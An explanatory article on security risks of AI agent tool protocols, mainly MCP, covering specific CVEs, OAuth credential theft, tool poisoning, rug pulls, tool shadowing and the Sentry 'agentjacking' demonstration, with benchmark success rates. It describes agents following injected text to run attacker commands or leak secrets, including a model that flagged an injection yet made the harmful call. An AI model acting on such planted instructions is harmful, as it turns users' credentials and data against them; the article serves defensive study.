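# Security risks of AI agent tool protocols, and when attackers begin targeting them

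## What is an agent tool protocol, and whom does it trust?

An agent tool protocol is a shared set of rules that AI agents use to find and call outside tools and services. An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it act as well as write, for example by searching a database, editing a file or sending a message. The protocol specifies how outside software offers these actions to the model, how the model requests them, and how the software returns the results. The most widely studied tool protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024.

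Tool protocols matter for security because they connect a model that reads text from many sources to the passwords, keys and tokens that open mailboxes, code repositories and company databases. An attacker can target the software that carries the requests or the text that the model reads. Early attacks on MCP were mostly demonstrations by researchers, but confirmed exploitation followed between late 2025 and late 2026. Anyone who deploys a new interface has to decide how much to spend on protecting it, usually before any attack is visible, so it helps to know what attracts attackers and how soon they come.

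Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) describes the problem MCP was meant to solve, which was that every new data source needed its own custom connector. Connecting ten AI applications to a hundred tools could require a thousand integrations, according to *MCP*, from the newsletter aicentral. With a common protocol, each application and each tool needs one implementation, or 110 in all. OpenAI announced support in March 2025, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division followed. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects.

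Use of MCP has grown very fast since. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads*, reports that monthly downloads of MCP developer kits rose from roughly 90 million to more than 700 million in the year to November 2026. Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Counts of tool calls are better. Anthropic's model, Claude, was making more than 1.2 billion tool calls a month in early 2026, according to *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから* in the Japanese trade publication ITmedia. Calls by ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

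Most of the systems behind these calls already existed. When the software company Zuplo (2026) surveyed MCP developers in late 2025, 58% were wrapping an existing API, the interface through which programs already called a service. An MCP server therefore often adds a new way to reach an existing system, whose data was valuable to thieves before any agent could access it.

### Host, client and server

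MCP divides the work among three pieces of software. The host is the AI application that a person uses, such as a chat program or a code editor. The client is a connector inside the host, and the host creates one client for each server. The server is the program that offers tools. It may run on the user's computer or on another company's machine.

Most of the responsibility for security falls on the host. Under the current specification (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026), the host controls which connections exist, enforces consent and keeps the full conversation. A server should receive only the information it needs, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The model never contacts a data source directly. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the host as the security boundary for the whole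 system.

The first design principle in the same specification is that servers should be extremely easy to build. This helps explain the protocol's spread, but it also means that people with very different levels of skill and care write the servers. The isolation mainly restricts what a server can read from the conversation. The server can still supply text that the model will read.

### One request, step by step

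Suppose a user asks an assistant for the weather in New York, and the assistant has a weather tool like the one in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026).

A user or administrator first adds the weather server to the host's settings. The client can then request the protocol versions and features the server supports, and since the July 2026 revision of MCP every server must be able to respond to this request. The response can include the server's name, but the operator chose that name and the protocol does not guarantee that it is unique, so the user is relying on having picked the right program or web address. Once added, a local server runs with the user's privileges on the machine, and a remote server receives whatever access the user grants it.

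Next the client requests a list of tools. The server returns an entry called "get_weather", with a one-line description and a schema, which formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts, in this case a city name or zip code. The host relies on the server's operator to describe the tool accurately, because no step in the protocol compares the description with what the code does. When *MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed MCP in April 2026, the protocol also did not require operators to sign tool definitions or tie them to a fixed version. A tool that was harmless when the user approved it can become harmful later, which security researchers call a rug pull.

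The host then places the description in the model's context, which is the text the model processes before it generates a response. The context also holds the host's own instructions, the user's question and the definitions of every other available tool. Models have no fully reliable way to tell a user's instructions from text that someone else wrote. This gives the server's operator, who may be a stranger, some influence over the user's assistant, and an attacker can abuse it by planting instructions in the description (tool poisoning). The specification requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, which are optional hints about its behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but the model still has to read the description to use the tool.

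The model selects "get_weather" and fills in "New York" based on the question and the descriptions. The user is delegating this decision to the model, and the host is the only check on it. The host can show the proposed call and wait for approval. The specification recommends human approval ("should") but does not require it ("must"), so a host that runs every call without asking still complies. This was already true of the first version, Model Context Protocol (2024). Commercial pressure favours fewer interruptions. Faisal reports that the features Anthropic added in November 2026 are meant to let agents work for longer without a person watching.

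The client now sends the call, and the server carries it out by querying a weather service, typically with the server operator's credentials. The weather service relies on the server to make proper requests, and the server relies on the client to pass on what the user wanted. The security consultant Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that MCP does not inherently carry the user's identity from the host to the server. This hardly matters for a forecast, but a server with broad access to a payroll database may fetch records that the person asking has no right to see. Security engineers call such a server a confused deputy, meaning a privileged program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

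Finally, the server returns the result ("72°F, partly cloudy"), the host adds it to the context, and the model writes its answer. Trust now extends beyond the server to whoever supplied the content. A weather tool returns a few figures from one provider, but a tool that reads email or web pages returns text that anyone might have written, and the host adds that text to the same context as the user's instructions. The model may then call a tool on a different server. Users routinely combine several servers in one session, and tools that are safe separately, such as a mail reader and a file tool, can be unsafe together. The risk therefore depends on the session as a whole, as the protocol's maintainers wrote on their blog in March 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

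### Local and remote servers

The steps above are the same wherever the server runs, but who can attack the server depends on how messages reach it. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines two standard transports. With the stdio transport, the client starts the server as a local program and exchanges messages with it through the program's standard input and output. With the HTTP transport, the client sends each message as a web request to the server's web address. An HTTP server can also run on the user's own machine, but it is usually meant to serve clients elsewhere. Model Context Protocol's official *Security Best Practices* covers the risks of both transports, and the table compares the typical cases.

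| | Local server over stdio | Remote server over HTTP |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The client, on the user's machine | An operator, often another company |
| Who can send it messages | The client that started it | Anyone who can reach the address, unless the operator restricts access |
| What authority it has | The client's privileges, often including the user's files | The operator's credentials, plus any access the user grants |
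| Where its credentials come from | The program's environment, meaning settings it receives at start-up | A token in each request, if the operator requires one |
| How its tool descriptions change | Usually through a package update that the user installs | Whenever the operator chooses |

The main worry with a local server is its code, since installing the server means running someone else's program. A remote server adds the question of who else can call it.

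That question is one of authorization, the check on whether a caller may do what it asks. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes this check optional. HTTP servers that support it should use OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application a limited token instead of handing over a password. Servers that communicate over standard input and output (stdio) should instead take their credentials from the environment. The protocol's origins suggest why its designers made the check optional. Willison's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), published on launch day, described the first working version as a desktop application that started servers as processes and communicated with them over stdio. When one client is attached to one program on one computer, the program has no unknown callers to refuse. Remote servers that offer only public information, such as a weather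 forecast, do not need the check either.

Problems arise when someone puts a server with powerful tools on a network. The protocol works equally well with or without authorization, so no error message alerts the operator that it is missing. In the Zuplo survey, a quarter of MCP servers had no authentication, meaning they didn't check who was calling. This figure is only a rough guide because the respondents came from Zuplo's own network and the wider MCP community.

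A server that accepts tokens must reject any issued for a different service, because otherwise an attacker could steal a token from one service and use it at another. According to *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), a typical deployment may involve several clients, servers and token issuers, as well as the databases behind them. Each must establish which of the others to accept.

Besides MCP, agent protocols include Agent2Agent, which lets agents hand work to one another, and the Agent Network Protocol, which has a similar purpose. Gaire and colleagues describe both as coordination standards that complement MCP, which handles tool execution. Most published evidence on attacks concerns MCP. The lessons from these attacks probably apply to any agent that reads text from an outside party while holding credentials that matter, though there is much less data to test this.

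### What counts as an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its configuration, that lets someone do what the operator did not intend. An exploit is a method of using that flaw. A CVE is a public identifier for one known vulnerability, so that suppliers and defenders know they are discussing the same one. CVE-2025-6514 identifies a flaw in mcp-remote, a widely used program for making MCP connections. Shen and colleagues recount that the flaw could let an attacker run commands on the machine of a user who connected to a malicious server.

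Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions when it appears in material the model reads. It can work even when every program involved runs as written, so a supplier often has nothing simple to patch.

A honeypot is a decoy system set up to record what attackers do. Legitimate users have no reason to contact it, so nearly everything it records is scanning or an attack.

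With these terms in hand, the claim that attackers have begun to target MCP can mean any of four things.

1. Discovery means finding that a server answers at some internet address. Automated scanners sweep the whole internet for services of every kind, and a new server will receive their visits whether or not the people running them have heard of MCP. A connection in a log is weak evidence of interest in agent tools.

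2. Protocol-aware scanning means sending a valid MCP message, such as a request for the list of tools. Somebody has now written software with MCP in mind. If the server has no authorization, the reply amounts to an inventory of what a caller could do there. Researchers send the same messages when they count servers, so the sender's intent can remain unclear.

3. Exploitation of a software flaw means using a vulnerability in a server, a client or related software to run commands or take data. It includes calling a powerful tool on a server whose operator left out authentication. Often no language model takes part, and the technique may be a generic one that attackers have used on ordinary websites for years. Confirmed exploitation shows that someone found the software worth attacking. It does not show that they took any interest in agents.

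4. Manipulation of the agent through the protocol means supplying text, in a tool's description or its results, that leads the model to misuse its legitimate tools with the user's authority. The attacker has to know something about how agents behave, but may never need to break into the victim's systems.

Honeypots detect some of these stages much better than others. A decoy server can record scanning, and it can record exploitation if it imitates the flawed software closely enough. It will record little manipulation of agents, because those attacks go from a server or document to an agent, and a decoy server usually has no agent connected to it. Evidence of manipulation has to come from malicious packages, incident investigations and the agents' own logs. The stages also need not occur in order. An attacker who publishes a malicious server can skip scanning, because the victims install it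 themselves.

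## How do ordinary software flaws expose tool servers?

Tool servers contain the same kinds of flaws as other programs that take requests from strangers. Some do not check who is making a request. Some run text from a request as an operating system command, or open files outside the folder they are supposed to stay in. Some clients also send login credentials to the wrong place. Web developers have long had remedies for all of these flaws.

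The model fills in the arguments of each call to a tool server. An attacker who cannot reach the server over the network may therefore still get a harmful argument to it by planting text in a document that the model will read. This can make a flaw serious even if it would hardly matter in a program that only its owner uses.

### Missing authentication

When developers leave out authentication, it is usually because they expect that only one trusted program can reach the server. That assumption can fail even if the server runs on the user's own computer and has no public internet address.

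The official MCP Python SDK, which developers use to build servers and clients, had a flaw that let web pages reach some local servers. According to an advisory in GitLab's database, attackers could use DNS rebinding to reach local servers that used HTTP without authentication. In this attack, the victim opens a page on the attacker's site, and the attacker then changes the site's DNS record so that the site's name points to the victim's own computer. The browser still treats the local server as part of the attacker's site, so it lets the page's code send requests to the server and read the replies. The attacker can then call the server's tools on the user's behalf. Stdio servers are immune to this attack because they have no web address.

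Since version 1.23.0, the SDK has blocked these requests by default on local servers that developers create in the usual way. Developers who assemble a server from the SDK's lower-level parts must enable the protection themselves. Requiring a token from every caller protects the server more fully, as does using stdio when only one local program needs it.

A server that requires tokens can still fail to check what each token lets its holder access. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes such a flaw in the same SDK. The server kept each client's work in a separate session but did not check that a session belonged to the client requesting it, so anyone who knew a session's ID could access another client's session. The IDs are random, so an attacker would first have to find one in a log or by watching network traffic. Version 1.27.2 fixed the flaw by recording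 who created each session.

### Command injection

Command injection happens when a program builds an operating-system command from text an outsider supplied, and part of that text runs as a command. The best-known MCP case is the flaw in mcp-remote (CVE-2025-6514). The security company JFrog found it, and it scored 9.6 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale, according to TrueFoundry. When a server requires a login, it sends the client the web address of the login page. mcp-remote took this address from whatever server it had connected to and passed it to the operating system to open in a browser, so a malicious server could send an address that contained a command.

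The fix is to check that the text is a web address and to open it without passing it to the system's command interpreter. A firewall that blocks incoming connections would not have helped, because the victim's client connected to the attacker's server.

### Path and argument errors in Anthropic's Git server

A path error lets a caller reach files outside the folder a server is meant to share. An argument error lets a caller slip an option into a command where a plain value, such as a file name, belongs. The security company Cyata found both in Anthropic's official server for Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code, and describes three flaws in *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*.

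- CVE-2025-68145: The operator could restrict the server to one repository, meaning a folder whose history Git tracks. The server accepted this setting but never compared it with the folder named in each call, so a caller could name any repository on the machine.
- CVE-2025-68143: A tool for creating repositories accepted any folder. A caller could turn a folder of private login keys into a repository and then use the server's other tools to read the keys into the model's context.
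- CVE-2025-68144: The tool for comparing versions passed its argument straight to Git. A caller could supply an option in place of a version name, and one of Git's options writes the output to a file. The output was usually empty, so the effect was to wipe a file of the caller's choice.

The model is the caller in each case, and an attacker could steer it with text in a project's README file, a bug report or a web page. The flaws were limited on their own, because an attacker who got the model to read a private key into its context would still need a way to get the key out. The Hacker News (2026) lists CVSS version 3 scores of 8.1 for the argument error and 7.1 for the missing repository check, but version 4 scores of 6.4 and 6.3.

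The danger grew when the Git server ran beside Anthropic's Filesystem server, which reads and writes files. The Git server could not write text of the attacker's choosing, but the Filesystem server could, as could the file-writing functions built into many code editors. Cyata first considered Git's hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at set moments, but hooks need permission to run as programs, and the Filesystem server could not grant it. Git's filters do not need that permission. They are commands, named in a repository's settings, that Git runs when someone stages a file (marks it for the next saved version). An attacker could have the model create a repository in any writable folder, write the settings and a script through the Filesystem server, and then stage a file through the Git server, which would cause Git to run the script.

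A reviewer who examined the Filesystem server alone would have found nothing wrong, since writing files is what it is designed to do. Techzine therefore advises organisations to judge an agent's permissions as a whole instead of tool by tool. The advice is sound but laborious to follow, because ten servers make 45 pairs to check, and an attack may need a combination of three.

The maintainers removed the repository-creating tool in version 2025.9.25 because the server was only meant to work on existing repositories, according to *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. They fixed the argument error by adding two input checks, which INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) describes. The server now rejects any value that begins with a hyphen, as options do, and confirms that any other value names a real version in the repository. Cyata recommends version 2025.12.18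 or later, which fixes all three flaws.

These fixes were short but took almost six months. Cyata reported the path errors on June 24, 2025, and the next day the report was marked "informative", a label for findings that need no repair. Anthropic reopened the case on July 24, after Cyata sent a second report describing the argument error and a way to run code. It accepted the report in September, and the CVEs and the last fix followed on December 17. Reviewers who rate flaws one at a time will tend to underrate flaws that are more dangerous in combination.

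A sandbox would have limited the damage in the meantime, because it restricts what a program can reach even when the program's own checks fail. If an operator had confined both servers to one project folder, the private keys elsewhere on the machine would have been out of reach. The attacker's script could still have run inside the sandbox, with access to the project's code and any passwords stored there.

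### The dispute over stdio

Because the client starts each stdio server, the host's settings must include a command to start it. On April 15, 2026, the security company OX Security argued that this arrangement is itself a vulnerability. According to OX's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, Anthropic's official SDKs pass the configured command to the operating system without checking it, whatever the programming language. The command runs even if it doesn't start an MCP server, and the SDK reports the error only afterwards. OX estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable.

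To exploit this, an attacker must already control the command or its arguments. Normally the developer writes both into the application, and outsiders can't change them. An application becomes exploitable when it lets people add their own servers and then runs whatever command they enter. OX gained control of the command in several ways.

| Way in | Example | What the attacker needs first |
|---|---|---|
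| Web settings page without a login | Langflow | Network access to the application |
| Web settings page with a login | Letta | An account |
| Incomplete filter on commands | Flowise | Access to the settings, and a permitted program that can run other commands |
| Text planted for a coding agent | Windsurf | A user who pastes in the attacker's prompt |

The AI gateway LiteLLM also had a flaw of this kind, which anyone with an account could exploit. Letta, a platform for building agents, had tried to avoid the problem by offering only remote servers on its settings page. But Letta's backend still accepted stdio servers, so OX Security altered a request after it left the browser and ran commands on Letta's production machines.

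Langflow, an IBM-owned framework for building AI applications, had this problem and also lacked authentication. Its designers intended it for local use, but OX found more than 915 copies on the public internet. Each gave a session token to any visitor who requested one, and the visitor could then use it to add a stdio server and take over the machine. OX reported this on January 11, 2026, and received a direct acknowledgement only on March 18. This flaw is separate from those IBM disclosed in Langflow in October 2026.

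Anthropic told OX that the SDKs' behaviour was expected. Its reason, quoted in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, was that an attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". OX reports that Anthropic also called the stdio design a secure default and said developers were responsible for checking input. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio.

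Anthropic's position has considerable merit. The stdio transport is meant to start programs, and every major programming language has a function that does the same. A developer who connects such a function to a public web form has made a mistake, whichever library supplied it. It would also be hard for the SDK to separate safe commands from harmful ones, because people start legitimate servers with general-purpose launchers that can run almost anything.

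OX's own test of Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, supports this. Flowise allowed only certain programs and stripped out special characters, but OX got past the filter in one step by using an option of a permitted launcher. Yet OX says one change that would protect everyone downstream is a list of permitted commands in the SDK. If that list contained only program names, attackers could bypass it the same way. A list of complete commands, fixed in advance by the developer, would be much harder to bypass, but users could no longer add servers the developer had not foreseen.

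Anthropic's argument that users give permission is weaker. It holds for a code editor that shows its user a change to the settings and waits for approval. But in the editor Windsurf, OX found that the agent changed the settings file without showing the user what it would alter, and that the new command then ran with no further action. In a web application, the person who adds the server may be the attacker, and nobody asks the machine's owner for permission. The same mistake appeared in many separate projects (OX lists ten CVEs), which suggests that developers did not see the danger. OX had proposed making them set an option labelled as unsafe before the SDK would run arbitrary commands. Determined developers could still have gone ahead, but the option would have warned the others and required little extra work. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, sided with OX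 in Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*. OX has a commercial interest, since it sells a product that now detects the pattern.

On balance, the SDK contains a hazard that becomes a vulnerability in particular applications. The SDK alone does not give outsiders access, so its download count is a poor guide to how many people are at risk. The precautions are much the same on either view. An application should require a login before anyone can change its server settings, offer preset commands where it can, and run the servers in a sandbox without access to databases and keys they do not need.

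### Misdirected login credentials

Adding a login creates another risk, because the client usually learns where to log in from the tool server. In OAuth, the standard that MCP uses, the user signs in at a separate service called the authorization server, which then gives the client an authorization code. The client exchanges this code for an access token. To prove its identity, it sends a client secret, a kind of password for the application. It also sends a one-time value, the PKCE proof key, to prove that it began this sign-in. Anyone who has the code, the secret and the proof key can complete the exchange in the client's place.

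In September 2026, the maintainers of the MCP Python SDK disclosed a flaw that could let a malicious server steal an application's OAuth credentials. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes the maintainers' advisory and the findings of Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw. The attack works only if the application holds credentials for a genuine login service and connects to a server the attacker runs.

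1. The client contacts the malicious server, which replies that a login is necessary.
2. The client asks where the login service is, and the server directs it to details that the attacker wrote.
3. Those details give the genuine service's address for the sign-in page, but the attacker's address for the token endpoint, where the client exchanges its code for a token.
4. The user signs in on the genuine page, where nothing looks wrong, and the genuine service returns an authorization code to the client.
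5. The client sends the code, the client secret and the proof key to the attacker's address.
6. The attacker presents them to the genuine service and receives an access token with all the permissions the user granted the application.

Cycode carried out the whole exchange in a test. When a program logs in on its own account, the attack doesn't need a person to sign in, and the client sends its credentials to the attacker. The maintainers rated this case 7.5 on CVSS and the interactive case 6.5. The client secret keeps working until someone changes it. The flaw did not affect stdio clients, clients that attach their own tokens, or servers built with the SDK.

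*MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass*, by the penetration tester Belt, had described essentially the same attack, with a working demonstration, before a patch existed. Anthropic confirmed Belt's analysis but closed the report as a duplicate because the protocol's maintainers were already tracking the issue in public. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 of the SDK, released on September 7, fixed the flaw. A patched client determines which login service it expects before fetching any details, and rejects details that name a different one.

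Installing the new version is not always enough. For programs that log in without a person, the advisory warns that "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=", which names the login service the credentials belong to. The SDK cannot infer the service because the developer supplied the credentials directly. Version 1.30.0 produces a warning, but Python hides warnings of that type by default. Operators should also clear stored client registrations and change the secret of any client that may have connected to an untrusted server. No CVE existed as of September 29, so a scanner that relies on CVE numbers would have missed the flaw.

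Servers can also send credentials to the wrong place. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* (2026) examines MCP servers that connect many clients to one online service. Each client registers separately with the server, but the server uses a single client ID with the service. Because the service cannot tell the clients apart, a user's earlier approval of one may carry over to another that an attacker has registered. If the user then clicks the attacker's link, the server can send the resulting login code to the attacker's address, which Obsidian calls a one-click account takeover. Such a server should ask the user to approve each new client before it passes the login on.

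### What the July 2026 revision changed

The maintainers tightened the protocol's login rules in the revision of July 28, 2026, some weeks before the Python repairs. According to the announcement, implementers spend most of their integration time on authorization (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Three of the changes directly concern misdirected credentials.

- Checking the issuer: Login services should now include their own name, the issuer, when they return an authorization code. If the name is present, the client must compare it with the one it recorded before the sign-in, and must not send the code anywhere if the two differ.
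- Binding credentials: A client must store credentials under the name of the login service that issued them and must not use them with any other. If a server changes its login service, the client has to register again. The changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026) presents this as a clarification.
- Registration: The revision deprecates Dynamic Client Registration, in which a client introduces itself to a login service and receives an ID on the spot. Clients should instead use as their ID a web address where they publish a description of themselves, which the login service can fetch and check.

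Tabata points out that none of these ideas is new to OAuth. Deployments also need other protections. WorkOS (2026) notes that implementers still often omit two older requirements. Since June 2025, clients have had to state which server a token is for, and servers have had to reject tokens meant for any other server.

The Python flaw shows that a developer could add the new issuer check and still leave users open to the attack. Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 1.29.0* found no issuer validation in that version at the end of July 2026, whereas Zuplo found the new check in version 2.0.0, yet both versions were vulnerable. This is probably because the check compares the name in the response with a name the client recorded earlier. If the attacker wrote the login details and put the genuine service's name in them, the two names match, and the client sends the code to the attacker's address. A program that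 logs in without a person receives no sign-in response, so there is nothing to compare. According to the specification, the check gives no protection unless the recorded name is authentic.

The revision leaves other decisions to implementers. Authorization is still optional. Login services "should" send their name but don't have to, and the client proceeds if a service neither sends its name nor advertises that it will. Model Context Protocol states that a later revision is expected to require the name. The specification doesn't cover how login services work internally. Clients are supposed to request only the permissions they need, but they must accept the server's statement of what an operation requires, so the user or the login service has to stop an operator who asks for too much.

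The revision also moved some security work from the protocol to the people who write servers. It removed protocol-level sessions, so each request is now self-contained and any copy of a server can answer it. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a half-finished order, can issue a handle, a label that the model passes back with its next call. The maintainers prefer this because the model can see the handle and carry it from one tool to another.

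The practitioner Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that this visibility is also a weakness, because anyone who can read the conversation or plant text in it may obtain a handle or substitute another. Kale recommends that servers validate the handle on every request and tie long-running tasks to a user's identity. The problem closely resembles the SDK's earlier session flaw, in which knowing an ID was enough to get past the separation between clients. One SDK update fixed that flaw on every server that installed it, but handles belong to each server's own code, so each developer has to write the ownership check. A developer who instead treats a hard-to-guess handle as proof of identity will recreate the session flaw.

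## How can text supplied by a tool mislead the model?

Ordinary injection flaws can be fixed cleanly because a program can keep commands separate from data. For example, a well-written database application sends its command and a customer's name separately, so the database never treats the name as a command. A language model has no such separation because all its input shares one context, so prompt injection can succeed even when the code has no faults.

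Hosts mark which parts of the model's input came from the user and which came from a tool, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight. But this training only creates a tendency, and no software enforces it. A strict ban on following instructions in outside text would make agents much less useful, since a user who asks an agent to install a program from its manual wants it to follow the manual. The agent has to judge which instructions serve the user's purpose, and an attacker can write text that makes a harmful step seem to serve that purpose.

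### Where the attacker's text comes in

In tool poisoning, an attacker puts misleading text in a tool's description or other metadata, which the model reads before it chooses any tool. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that an effective poisoned description has three parts: a condition for acting, the harmful action, and a plausible reason for it. In one of their examples, a fake security tool's description includes a rule that the agent must read the user's private login key before any file operation, supposedly to check permissions. When the user asks for a new file, the agent first reads the key with a legitimate file tool. It never calls the poisoned tool, so a log of tool calls would contain no calls to the attacker's server.

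A rug pull gets around any check made at installation. Even a local server can change without the user noticing. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When MCP Servers Attack*, point out that a server's installation instructions can include a setting that makes the host fetch the newest version at every launch, so the user approves one version and later runs another. The change may also be only in the code, as in the postmark-mcp package, which began copying its users' email to an outsider in 2025. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, use the rug pull to show the limits of reviewing tools in a registry. Reviewers see a tool's description and interface, but the tool can behave well until people trust it.

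One tool can also interfere with another, which the security company Invariant Labs named tool shadowing, according to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026). The model reads all the tool descriptions in one context, so a description from one server can contain a rule about another server's tool. In another MCPTox example, such a rule replaces the recipient of every email with the attacker's address and changes nothing else. Attackers can also imitate the names of genuine servers. Zhao and colleagues describe a malicious "official-paypal-server" beside the genuine "paypal-mcp-server", and a model may well pick the malicious one because its name looks official.

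A tool's results can contain hostile text even when the server is honest, because a mail server, for example, returns whatever strangers have sent. This text arrives after the user's request, so it is the newest material in the context and needs no condition to trigger it. Wang and colleagues moved attack texts written for tool results into tool descriptions. Against the model Qwen3-8b with its reasoning mode on, these succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for texts written as descriptions. A filter tuned on one kind of text may therefore miss the other.

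### How an outside report can lead to stolen data

Suppose a company gives its support agent access to a bug tracker, a customer database and an email account. A stranger files a bug report that asks whoever handles it to look up certain customers' records and email them to an address for verification. An employee then asks the agent to deal with the new reports.

| What the agent does | Permission that makes it possible | Narrower permission that would stop it |
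|---|---|---|
| Reads the stranger's report | Reading text that anyone can submit | Reading reports only after a person has checked them |
| Looks up the customers' records | Reading the whole database in the same session | Reading only the record of the customer who filed the report |
| Emails the records to the stranger | Sending to any address without approval | Sending only to addresses already on file |

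Each permission is reasonable for a support agent, but removing any one of them would stop this theft, so defenders can remove whichever the agent needs least. The permission to send is the easiest to overlook, because even a tool that only fetches web pages lets the agent send data out by putting it in the address it requests. Preventing theft doesn't prevent every harm, because if the agent can write to the database, the stranger's text could still lead it to delete records.

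### The Sentry demonstration

In June 2026 the security company Tenet Security demonstrated this kind of attack on coding agents and called it agentjacking. The company's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how the attack used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Developers connect their agents to Sentry's MCP server so the agents can look up and fix errors.

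1. A website that uses Sentry carries a key in its public code, so that visitors' browsers can report errors. The key allows writing only, and anyone can copy it.
2. The attacker uses the key to submit a fake error. It includes a "Resolution" section that looks like Sentry's own advice and contains a command.
3. A developer asks an agent to fix the unresolved errors, and the agent fetches the fake one through the MCP server.
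4. The agent runs the command with the developer's privileges. The command downloads and runs a package from npm, a public library of JavaScript software.

An agent with permission to run commands on a developer's machine can both read the keys stored there and send them elsewhere, which required two permissions in the support example.

According to HEAL Security, Tenet's package checked which sensitive settings were present and how large certain configuration files were, then reported this to Tenet. It did not take the secrets, but a criminal's package could have copied cloud keys, code repository tokens and login credentials.

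Tenet Security reports that more than 100 agents acted on its fake errors, at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers, which is good evidence that the attack works outside a purpose-built test bench. It is unclear which agents the reported 85% success rate covers. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* gives the rate after naming Claude Code, Cursor and Codex as the agents Tenet hijacked, while Forkast gives it for Claude Code alone. Tenet also counted 2,388 exposed organisations, which Forkast describes as organisations with valid keys that would accept an injected error. Sentry's keys are public by design, so an attacker could leave a fake report at any of these organisations, but the count does not show how many had an agent that would read one.

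Tenet told Sentry about the problem on June 3. The Next Web reports that Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its root, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one specific string. Sentry is partly right, because a company that collects errors from the public cannot predict which sentences a future model will treat as instructions. But it could mark the fields that outsiders wrote so that hosts could handle them differently. Telling agents to ignore untrusted data is a weak substitute, because they ran the code even when Tenet had given them that instruction.

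In follow-up work covered by SecurityWeek, Tenet aimed its fake report at Seer, Sentry's own AI agent. Seer adopted the false fix as its own, and a coding agent that trusted Seer ran the code. A rule such as "trust Seer but not error reports" would have failed, since the attacker's text had passed from the report to Seer. In a lab test, Tenet also had one AI agent write attacks on another. Each refusal revealed wording that the target would accept, until an attack worked.

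### How often the attacks succeed

Wang and colleagues ran the first large test of tool poisoning. They took 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, wrote 1,348 malicious test cases with help from language models, and recorded which tools the tested models tried to call. Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid responses on average and in 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that tried to change one detail of a legitimate action, such as an email's recipient, succeeded more often (46.7%) than those that tried to make the agent take a separate action when the user did something related (26.7%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in under 3% of cases. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the malicious text.

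More capable models also tended to be more vulnerable. Turning on Qwen3-8b's reasoning mode raised the attack's success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. Wang and colleagues concluded that the attack exploits a model's skill at following instructions. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and reports success rates near 100% for GPT-4o and above 89% for the five most capable models it tested. All these results come from models that are now old.

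The best recent models are much harder to fool. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models in July 2026, each with 11 frameworks (software kits for building agents) and with OpenAI's plain programming interface. Each combination faced 45 attack scenarios, which included a harmless user request, a planted secret and a decoy web server to receive the secret. Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded, but rates for individual models ranged from almost zero to one half.

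| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resist attacks far better than its older ones, so more capable models are not always more vulnerable. Mistral Large 3, however, did twice as badly as its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most plausible explanation is the provider's investment in safety training. Comparisons between studies are much less reliable. DeepSeek-R1 fell for 70.9% of the MCPTox attacks but only 3.6% of Shaikh and Montaruli's, probably more because the tests differ than because of the model itself.

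Unlike Wang and colleagues, Shaikh and Montaruli let the tools run, so they could see what happened after the model made its choice. The secret reached the decoy server in 255 tests, or about 2.8% of those that produced a verdict. This figure understates the danger because in about half of the successful attacks, the agent called a tool on the malicious server. That tool only recorded the call in the experiment, but a real attacker's tool could have forwarded whatever the agent gave it.

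The attack's success rate depended heavily on its wording. Instructions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance requirement succeeded 66.0% of the time. Text disguised with unusual character encodings never worked in 209 tests. In 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call, so a model's warning does not guarantee safety.

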